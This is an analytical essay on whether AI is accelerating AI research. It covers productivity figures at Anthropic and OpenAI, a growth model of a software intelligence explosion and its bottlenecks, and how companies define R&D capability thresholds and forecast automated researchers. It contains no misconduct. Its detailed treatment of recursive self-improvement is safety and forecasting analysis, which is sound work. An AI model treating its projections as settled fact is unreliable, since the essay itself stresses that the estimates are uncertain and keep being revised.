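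No published figure gives p, though the 26% comes closest. If Claude's supervisors spent no time on that 26%, and nothing else had changed, the speedup would be only 1.35. Most of the gain probably comes from work that people and Claude share. For example, if the work Claude leads goes ten times as fast, the 64% that people and Claude share goes twice as fast and the remaining 10% is unchanged, the overall speedup is 1/(0.026 + 0.32 + 0.10), or about 2.2. If the shared work goes only 1.5 times as fast, the speedup falls to 1.8. The index measures how much of the work Claude takes part in, but not how much time Claude saves on that work.

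### Why activity overstates progress

Other figures from inside Anthropic are much larger. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their quality. In an October 2025 post, the AI safety organization Redwood Research guessed that engineers whose AI tools wrote 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. Thomas Kwa of METR, giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, considers what the eightfold figure implies if the rest of the job is a bottleneck. If each piece of progress needs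 a fixed amount of code and of other work, and the other work used to take half of an engineer's time, then even instant coding could only double the code that engineers produce. An eightfold rise would mean that the other work used to take no more than an eighth of their time, that AI has sped up the other work too, or that the additional code contributes less to progress.

Some of the work AI does probably contributes less to progress, because people use cheap labor for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic didn't save four years of work, since it would probably never have assigned anyone to the job.

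Asking researchers how much more they get done avoids the problem of counting lines of code, but it depends on them judging their own output well. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR's research shows that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) said that a survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

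OpenAI asked its researchers more concretely what share of their team's headcount they would trade for three months of access to the best agents. The median answer among 101 people was 40%. If 60 people with agents produce as much as 100 without them, each person is about 1.7 times as productive. Someone who produced four times as much with agents should be willing to give up 75% of the team. The surveys cover different companies and months, so the gap doesn't show that either group was wrong. But people may well give a lower estimate of their productivity gain when they have to consider what their team would lose.

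Even a real gain in output wouldn't raise progress by the same amount. A researcher who finishes four times as many experiments may still have to wait for chips, or may learn little from most of the extra ones. Experiments per active researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the company's compute supply had also grown a lot, so agents may not account for all of the increase.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes how METR tried to measure progress directly from what Anthropic's models can do. METR took Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks and compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025. The index rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's rough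 guess was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which would make AI's own contribution a factor of about 1.7.

| What the figure measures | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day, Anthropic, against 2024 | 8 |
| Researchers' estimates of their own output, Anthropic, against no AI | 4 |
| Agent runtime against human working time, OpenAI, August | 3.1 |
| Value implied by the headcount question, OpenAI | 1.7 |
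| Growth in model ability, Anthropic, against the earlier trend | 1.9 |

The figures that come closest to measuring finished progress are the smallest, and they have limitations. The index covers well-specified tasks, where agents help most, and METR had no controlled experiment to separate AI's effect from other causes. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4 times. Anthropic's own view was similar to METR's but less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company told the public in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version of the same document, the company's central estimate was just under two times, and it considered a higher figure plausible.

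A speedup of 1.7 is much less than eightfold, but it is large for a whole field, and it came while people still led most of the work. This is good evidence that AI can speed up progress without taking over research direction, but it doesn't show how much further faster execution can go. Agents could produce a speedup of 1.7 by making just under half of the research process ten times as fast, or by making 95% of it 1.8 times as fast. Speeding up the same parts further could raise the total to at most about 1.8 in the first case, where the gains from execution are almost exhausted, and to at most 20 in the second.

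Telling these cases apart requires seeing whether progress slows as agents improve. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That favors the higher ceiling, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check how close the company is to any of them.

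## Whether automated discovery would feed on itself

Amdahl's law limits the speedup only while people still do part of the work. If AI systems could do all of it, including choosing problems and devising methods, each improvement they found would give a company better AI researchers, or more of them, to look for the next one. Whether progress kept accelerating would depend on how quickly improvements got harder to find.

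*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), written for the research organization Forethought, examines whether automated discovery would speed up further discovery. It defines a software intelligence explosion as AI software improving faster and faster while the amount of hardware stays the same. Eth and Davidson hold hardware fixed because chips take a long time to design and manufacture, so a feedback loop that needed only software could run much faster.

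### The argument, premise by premise

The argument has five premises:

1. Better software can make AI much more capable without more hardware.
2. AI systems will be able to do every task in AI software research.
3. A company will be able to run enough of these systems to do far more research than its people can.
4. Each software improvement will add to this research capacity on the same chips.
5. The capacity will grow faster than the difficulty of finding further improvements.

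There is good evidence that software is important. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. The cost of running a model of a given ability halved about every 3.6 months after late 2021, though cheaper chips and lower profit margins explain part of that. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency in general doubles about every six months.

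The requirement that AI can do every task is the assumption of this section, and the agents of 2026 don't yet meet it.

A company could run a very large number of AI researchers because training a model takes far more compute than running one copy. In early 2025, the chips that trained a leading model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. This number rises as models grow, because under the Chinchilla rule, a hundred times the training compute goes into a model ten times as large, and the chips that trained it can run ten times as many copies. Eth and Davidson expected many millions of copies within a few years. They added that the first fully capable systems might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. They expected this gap to shrink quickly,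 and guessed that the new workforce would cut the doubling time of software efficiency from six months to one or two months.

Better software can add research capacity by reducing the compute AI systems need to run. If each AI researcher needs half as much compute, the same chips can run twice as many. Eth and Davidson also count an improvement in ability as a doubling if it raises research output as much as running twice as many copies would.

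The last premise is the most disputed. In one illustration, an AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two such systems. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months, so progress slows. If it takes only three papers, they need a month and a half, so progress accelerates. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the number of systems grows faster than the number of papers needed.

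### A growth model

Economists often describe this kind of race with a short equation. Let A be the level of AI software and L the amount of research effort. Then, in suitable units,

growth rate of A = L^λ × A^(−β).

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. Twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast if λ is 1, but only about 1.5 times as fast if λ is 0.6, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0.4, each time software doubles, the same effort produces growth at 76% of the previous rate.

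While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. For steady growth, L^λ must grow as fast as A^β, so software doubles λ/β times each time effort doubles. This ratio is r, the returns to research.

Once AI supplies all the effort, L rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = A^(λ − β).

Growth therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r is larger than 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before, which is about 87% as long when λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, and about 115% when the values are swapped. The table assumes the first doubling takes 30 days.

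| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = β | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r | 1.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Second doubling | 26 days | 30 days | 34 days |
| Fifth doubling | 17 days | 30 days | 52 days |
| Tenth doubling | 9 days | 30 days | 104 days |
| Time for all ten | 5.8 months | 10 months | 20.2 months |

Taken literally, the first column implies infinitely good software in less than eight months. That is impossible, so r must fall at some point, and the model can describe only the period before then.

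Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1, but slowing progress can still be very fast if it starts fast enough. In the last column, progress slows throughout, yet software becomes about a thousand times as good in under two years. Eth and Davidson make the same point with an r of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month, which gives a roughly thirtyfold improvement within a year.

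Their own doubling times assume that λ is 1, which means researchers never duplicate work. With an r of 1.5, each doubling would then take 79% as long as the last, instead of 87%. For a given r, a lower λ weakens the acceleration but doesn't reverse it. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates the same loop with fixed compute, and adds a parameter for how much progress speeds up as soon as the new systems start work.

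### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from historical data by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. One study found that the typical class of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year over several decades. The American programming workforce and the number of computer science degrees each grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of about 4. Eth and Davidson advise particular caution with this figure and take the rest of their estimates from Epoch AI.

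| Area | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency with data | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | 4 |

Image recognition is the most relevant of these because it uses the same basic technology as language models. Its estimated r ranges from 0.8 to 2.4 (5th to 95th percentile). Such studies leave out new abilities and improvements made after the main training. Eth and Davidson think accounting for each might double r, so they raise their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware. They give a 30% to 60% chance that full automation would lead to a software intelligence explosion if hardware stayed fixed and nobody intervened.

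Both adjustments are judgments, and either could move the estimate from one side of 1 to the other. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models that also straddle 1. It warns that the available measures of research effort and its results are very imperfect. For instance, if efficiency doubles every 8 months and research effort every 12, r is 1.5. But if better tools and talent meant that true effort was doubling every 6 months, r would be only 0.75.

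There is even less evidence about λ. In the LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one reader said they could find no justification for the paper's estimate of diminishing returns to parallel labor, and worried that the formal presentation would make guesses look like evidence. This is a fair criticism of anyone who uses the model to predict a date. The model is more useful for showing which assumptions the conclusion depends on, such as the supply of compute.

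### Limited compute for experiments

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and the supply of chips grew throughout the period covered by the estimates of r. Some of the progress that those estimates attribute to researchers may have come from extra compute.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple way to include compute, in which it matters as much as labor. Research effort is then the square root of labor times the square root of experimental compute, C:

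research effort = L^0.5 × C^0.5.

If C is fixed, doubling labor raises research effort by only 41%. In the example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the growth rate becomes A^(0.3 − 0.4), or A^(−0.1). The effective r falls from 1.5 to 0.75, so growth slows instead of exploding, and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last.

The main reply is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. If the compute needed for a useful experiment fell in proportion to A, the bottleneck would disappear from the equation. In this example, progress would accelerate even with a slower fall, as long as an eightfold improvement in software cut that compute by more than half.

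It is hard to say whether automated discovery would feed on itself. Eth and Davidson concede that experiments on models of a fixed size may become less informative as the best models improve. Researchers could test a model like GPT-3 for almost nothing and still learn little about a far more capable system. If useful experiments have to grow along with the best models, much of that saving disappears.

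AI researchers could also get more out of their experiments by choosing better ones, which Claude Opus 5.5 did in TasteVal 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts. They could find bugs before a run starts, stop runs once the question is answered, and analyze every result in depth. In the example, doubling the value of each experiment speeds up progress by about 23%, the same as doubling C. But a one-time gain doesn't change r. Research taste would have to keep improving along with the rest of the software to turn a slowdown into an acceleration. It has improved quickly so far, but nobody knows how much better than an expert's it can get.

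Eth and Davidson mention two other ways around the compute limit. Researchers can use small experiments to predict the results of large ones, as OpenAI did when it forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. They could also shift toward work that needs few chips, such as harnesses, prompts and short training runs. These are good reasons to doubt that fixed compute would stop progress, but weaker reasons to expect acceleration, because the easiest ideas that need few chips would run out too.

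Cotra's calculation suggests how strong the bottleneck already is. Suppose AI has made a company's models improve twice as fast, with no change in the growth of training compute. If better methods used to supply half of the improvement, methods must now improve three times as fast, or 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two-thirds. Because the pace of improvement in methods rises only with the square root of labor, researchers would have to work roughly four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten, since faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a figure of about 12.

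The agreement between 10 and 12 is weak evidence for the model, because people are poor judges of their own speedup and the square root is an assumption. If the model is roughly right, a tenfold gain in labor has only doubled the pace of progress.

### Time to train each generation

Training a leading model can take months, no matter how quickly AI researchers come up with ideas. If each generation could improve only modestly on the last and needed another long training run, training time would limit how quickly automated discovery could feed on itself.

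This objection loses much of its force if runs can get shorter. Suppose the first run takes two months and each later one takes 75% as long as its predecessor. All the runs together, however many there are, take less than

2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8 months.

If each takes 90% as long, the limit is 20 months. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) cites outside estimates that the largest runs take three to four months. Runs of that length would raise the eight-month figure to 12 to 16 months.

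To shorten training runs, a company has to use some of its efficiency gains for speed. A thirtyfold gain could cut a run to a third of its length and leave a factor of ten for a better model. Each generation then improves less, so an explosion needs an r high enough to cover both uses. Using a separate model, Davidson estimated that retraining would multiply the time from full automation to strongly superhuman AI by one to three. Companies can also improve a model's harness or give it a short round of further training without starting again. Training time therefore seems more likely to delay an explosion than to prevent one.

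### Ideas that run out

The model's β already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, but the model treats β as constant. A fixed set of chips can't support endless improvement, so r has to fall toward zero as software approaches the best that the hardware allows.

Eth and Davidson think the limit is probably far above the first systems that could automate research. They compare AI training with human learning: if a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second for 30 years (about 10^9 seconds), a person has used about 10^24 operations by productive adulthood, while the largest AI training runs in early 2025 used close to 10^26. They also note that computer hardware improved for decades with an estimated r of about 7, even though ideas for better chips were also getting harder to find.

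The brain comparison shows room for improvement, but a hundredfold gap is fewer than seven doublings. In the example with an r of 1.5 and a first doubling of 30 days, software would close that gap in under five months, and progress would by then be about 2.5 times as fast as at the start. Any further improvement depends on how much more efficiently a machine can learn than a brain. The comparison also leaves out whatever evolution built into the brain before birth.

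Some improvements might also stop because they work only on large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of a model for each token, might increase efficiency 1.1 times in a run of 10^20 operations but 4 times in a run of 10^25. Such methods become more valuable as compute grows, even without further research, so a forecast based on past progress would be too optimistic if compute were fixed.

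Davidson accepts the objection but thinks its effect is small, because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months. If the gain in the invented example rises smoothly from 1.1 to 4, it grows by about 30% with each tenfold increase in compute. Training compute that quadruples each year would then inflate the measured gain by only 4% between measurements three months apart, compared with a factor of 2.5 between measurements six years apart.

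That reply works well for methods that companies already use, but less well for methods that lose to the baseline until models reach a certain size. Even in quarterly measurements, such a method would appear as new progress when a company first adopted it. Eth and Davidson raise a version of this worry, that researchers may have been picking the easiest ideas at each new scale. If so, returns would drop once the scale stopped changing. Davidson asks companies to publish their measurements so that others can check them.

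### Recent evidence on software progress

Evidence since Eth and Davidson's paper has strengthened the premise that software drives AI progress. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year, which means doubling every 4.6 months rather than the six months that Eth and Davidson assumed.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, led the 2020 scaling study that Chinchilla corrected. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both statements can be true, because a company can need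 many chips to find methods that use few of them. The first supports the case for software, while the second supports the main objection to a feedback loop that runs on software alone.

Some of this progress comes from better data rather than better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of public methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used only 10^19 operations, so the balance may differ in leading models. AI can help filter and write training text, but some of the gain came from collecting more of the web, and a company can't repeat that indefinitely by adding research effort.

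*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) contains the most striking evidence of acceleration, the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models. This loss measures how well a model predicts unseen text before any later training. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose from about 40% for GPT-4 to 47% for the last model.

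OpenAI tested 13 models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the results for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown, because each further drop of the same size takes a larger increase in compute.

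A sevenfold change in the loss doesn't mean that AI progress became seven times as fast, because pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which produced much of the progress in the earlier period. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Progress in the recent models looks so fast partly because pretraining had improved so little before them.

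There are also doubts about the measurement. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear whether the figures correct for this. The company also admits that the test set is small. Broad capability indices don't show the same break in OpenAI's trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this is because models differ in how well they use long outputs.

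### Why AI's own contribution is still unclear

A fall in loss looks the same whether people or AI systems found the better method. Gw offers an explanation of OpenAI's data that doesn't depend on AI having helped with the research. The company had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have trained larger models in quick succession on chips it already had. Gw doesn't claim that this is certainly true, but considers it the default explanation unless there is a better one.

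Pachocki's post is partly consistent with this, since it describes an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as something that could conceivably come in 2027. That would be odd wording if AI discoveries had already caused the recent drop. But OpenAI researchers credited Codex with helping to generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining. Both people and AI probably contributed, and the loss data can't separate their contributions.

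Anthropic's acceleration could also have come from an advance in reinforcement learning that reached OpenAI earlier. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on LessWrong, notes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and agents were too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's models show a single speedup of about the same size in late 2025.

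This explanation is compatible with METR's guess that AI caused most of Anthropic's current acceleration. Anthropic redacted the reasons for that guess. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also thought that other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Reasoning models could therefore have started the acceleration, and AI research could be sustaining it.

Even a precise measure of AI's contribution wouldn't reveal r. When AI starts doing research that people used to do, L jumps and progress speeds up, whatever r is. Feedback takes longer to have an effect. In the example with an r of 1.5, software has to improve 32-fold before feedback alone doubles the pace. Starting from Ho and colleagues' rate of sixfold a year, that would take about 18 months, even if AI already did all the research and compute were no obstacle. We would expect a growing AI workforce to double the pace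 within a year whether r is high or low.

An experiment could isolate the effect of AI on researchers by letting only some of them use it, but METR (2026) considers an accurate estimate very difficult to get this way. Each improvement could instead be traced to the human or agent that found it. METR's *Notes* describe a project that classified human and agent contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun. Companies could do the same for the methods in their core training runs, then measure how much research effort each further doubling takes.

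## How forecasters and AI companies define the threshold

AI companies and forecasters have to plan before they have a good estimate of r, so they choose a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which a forecast changes or a developer promises extra safeguards. Some thresholds depend on which tasks AI can do, some on whether it could replace the people who do them, and others on how fast AI improves. The choice matters because AI could meet one kind of threshold without meeting the others. For example, a company could give agents many research tasks without dismissing anyone, and its models could improve faster even if no agent had an original idea.

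### OpenAI's intern and researcher

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*).

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI said that it had reached the first goal, the intern. An intern in this sense does well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

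This definition requires an intern to implement known approaches but not to discover anything. It is hard to check because it sets no success rate. In October, OpenAI's agents completed about 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, and the definition covers longer tasks that take a few days. But it also allows human direction, so a task could still count if a person had to step in. Whether OpenAI has an intern therefore depends on how much correction the definition allows.

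The automated AI researcher, planned for March 2028, is far more ambitious. Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI adds that it would work under human supervision on deep learning and alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. The two descriptions are compatible, since the system could choose a question and a human supervisor could still veto it.

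Neither label fits a system that invents good methods for problems people give it. Such a system would be much more than an intern, but it wouldn't choose its own questions. It could also make most of the discoveries described so far, including Muon and FlashAttention.

### Milestones based on what a company would give up

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defines its main research milestones by asking which workforce a company would rather lose:

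- **Automated Coder:** the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.
- **Superintelligence:** AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

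OpenAI's headcount survey was a milder version of the Automated Coder test. The median researcher surveyed would have given up 40% of the team to keep the best agents. A company reaches Automated Coder when it would give up all of its software engineers to keep its agents.

People might still be very useful after a company reaches one of these milestones. Suppose the best researchers in the world would make 1 unit of progress a month without AI, AI systems would make 1.2 without people, and the two together would make 5. The company has a Superhuman AI Researcher, since it would rather keep the AI than the people. But if it dismissed the people, its progress would fall by about three-quarters.

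The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts automation as a sequence in which AI first automates coding, then research taste, and may then set off an intelligence explosion. Once agents can write all the code, the pace of progress depends on how well they choose experiments and interpret the results.

To estimate when the Automated Coder milestone will be reached, the group first used METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete at a given success rate, based on how long those tasks take a person. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that this method has serious weaknesses. Nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. Forecasters also disagree about whether the trend will keep steepening, which can change the estimated date a great deal.

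They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they track the uplift minus 1. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, that amount is 0.5. If it doubles every six months, engineers will work twice as fast after six months, three times as fast after a year and five times as fast after eighteen months. Uplift is easier to relate to real work than a time horizon, but someone still has to decide how much uplift amounts to an Automated Coder.

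### The November 2026 forecast

In August 2026 the group's most aggressive forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. By November 10, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, everyone who wrote the group's new forecast thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

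In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that the 1.7-fold speedup from AI implied by METR's figures puts Anthropic five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speedup by November. The table shows when several of their methods now predict that a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive.

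| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulated futures with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Research taste, improving at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| AI's growing effect on software research for each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's data on how far AI has automated its R&D | Late 2027 |
| Staff estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

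The February date needs the most caution. To get it, the forecasters ran their existing model many times and discarded every simulated future that didn't match the 1.7-fold speedup. Since such a speedup was very unlikely under the model, the remaining futures were unusual. We may be in one of those rare futures, or the model may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues examined several reasons it might be wrong but reached no firm conclusions. When they also required the speedup to have been only 1.2-fold in May, the predicted date moved later.

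The other methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Most use data from Anthropic, and METR's estimate influenced the forecasters more than anything else did. According to Bot Mutiny, METR would not be surprised if the true rate of progress were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. If it is 1.3 times and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to only about 1.24 times the old rate.

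The forecasts have also changed often. The group's December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had. By spring, Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Frequent revision is reasonable when the evidence changes this quickly, but it suggests that the November dates could also move by a year or more.

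Research taste is another source of uncertainty. In the typical simulated future that matches the 1.7-fold speedup, AI had the taste of a median researcher by September 2026. TasteVal suggests that this is too low for choosing the next experiment, since Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the best experts. It may be too high for comparing whole research proposals, since most models in TASTE did no better than guessing. A single level of taste can't represent both skills, so a forecast that uses one may be too early if choosing problems turns out to be the bottleneck.

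### Anthropic's thresholds, from an entry-level job to the pace of progress

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to stronger precautions as its models become more capable. In March 2025, Anthropic split the policy's threshold for AI R&D in two. A model would cross one, called AI R&D-4, when it could fully automate entry-level AI research work, and the other when it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling".

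In its 2025 policy, Anthropic estimated that the effective compute behind the best models had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. It set the threshold for dramatic acceleration at two years of such growth in a single year, which is 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold.

The entry-level threshold became relevant first. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than the company would like.

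The difficulty is partly that a model may pass every test and still be unable to do an entry-level researcher's job, which also involves remembering last month's work, noticing when instructions make no sense and knowing when to ask for help. Failing a task that any such researcher can do shows that a model can't replace them, but once models pass all the available tests, a company has to rely on the opinions of people who work with the models.

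Those opinions proved to be weak support for the argument in Anthropic's February risk report that there was very little catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research. In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the evaluators did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that by August Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated and were not informative either, because models scored too high on them.

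Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 determination, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, which defined the AI R&D threshold by speed, as the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic had good reason to drop the old threshold, which it could no longer apply objectively. The timing may look suspicious, since it had just become hard to tell whether Anthropic's models had reached that threshold, but the change was part of a comprehensive rewrite of the policy.

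Readers soon found the new wording ambiguous. It could mean that AI doubles the rate at which models' overall capabilities improve, or that it doubles researchers' productivity. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1, published in April.

That clarification raised the threshold considerably. Anthropic's researchers had estimated in March that AI made them about four times as productive, so the company might already have crossed a threshold based on productivity. Cotra roughly calculated that doubling the pace of progress would require researchers to work about ten times as fast.

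Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists another update to the threshold among the policy's recent changes. Cotra summarizes the July version as having two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI automation, rather than extra compute or something else, caused the increase.

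The change of baseline could make the threshold considerably harder to reach. Suppose a capability index rose by an average of 8 points a year before AI helped much, but by 12 points a year during its fastest sustained period. Doubling the average would require 16 points a year, while doubling the fastest rate would require 24. However, the words "or expect" make the threshold easier to reach, because Anthropic can decide that it has crossed it before the faster progress shows up in its data.

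### Anthropic's determination

Anthropic said in August that AI had not yet doubled the pace of the company's research. Brinsa reports that METR used figures from the private version of that month's risk report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97, just short of double, from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

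In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on November 5, and Cotra argued the next day that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10 Anthropic told investors it had determined that it met the threshold. Anthropic based this determination on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

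One day earlier, Anthropic had published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's abilities and risks. In it, the company said it did not think Mythos 5.2 had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research as a whole.

This combination is a little awkward for a policy that grew out of judging models one at a time. Several models, better harnesses and researchers who have learned to delegate may together double progress. The company could then cross the threshold without being able to attribute the crossing to a particular model.

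### Levels at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets risk levels for several abilities, including AI self-improvement. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the High level in self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

The headcount survey gives a rough idea of how close OpenAI may be. If 60 people with agents produce as much as 100 without them, the agents do the work of 40 colleagues, or two for every three researchers, which is somewhat less than one assistant each. The comparison is loose because the survey concerned average colleagues rather than mid-career engineers, and many respondents may have found it hard to imagine losing part of their team.

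A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it is a research agent that surpasses human scientists, or if it helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for several months in a row. In OpenAI's example, a step like the one from its reasoning model o1 to o3 would have to take only about four weeks. Anthropic's twofold speedup would be far short of this fivefold one.

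OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on September 3, that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. None of the seven points the overview lists as most important is about self-improvement, even though OpenAI announced its research intern three days later. The two announcements don't conflict, since an intern that follows directions is well below a superhuman scientist. But an intern that could serve as everyone's engineering assistant could be near the High level for self-improvement.

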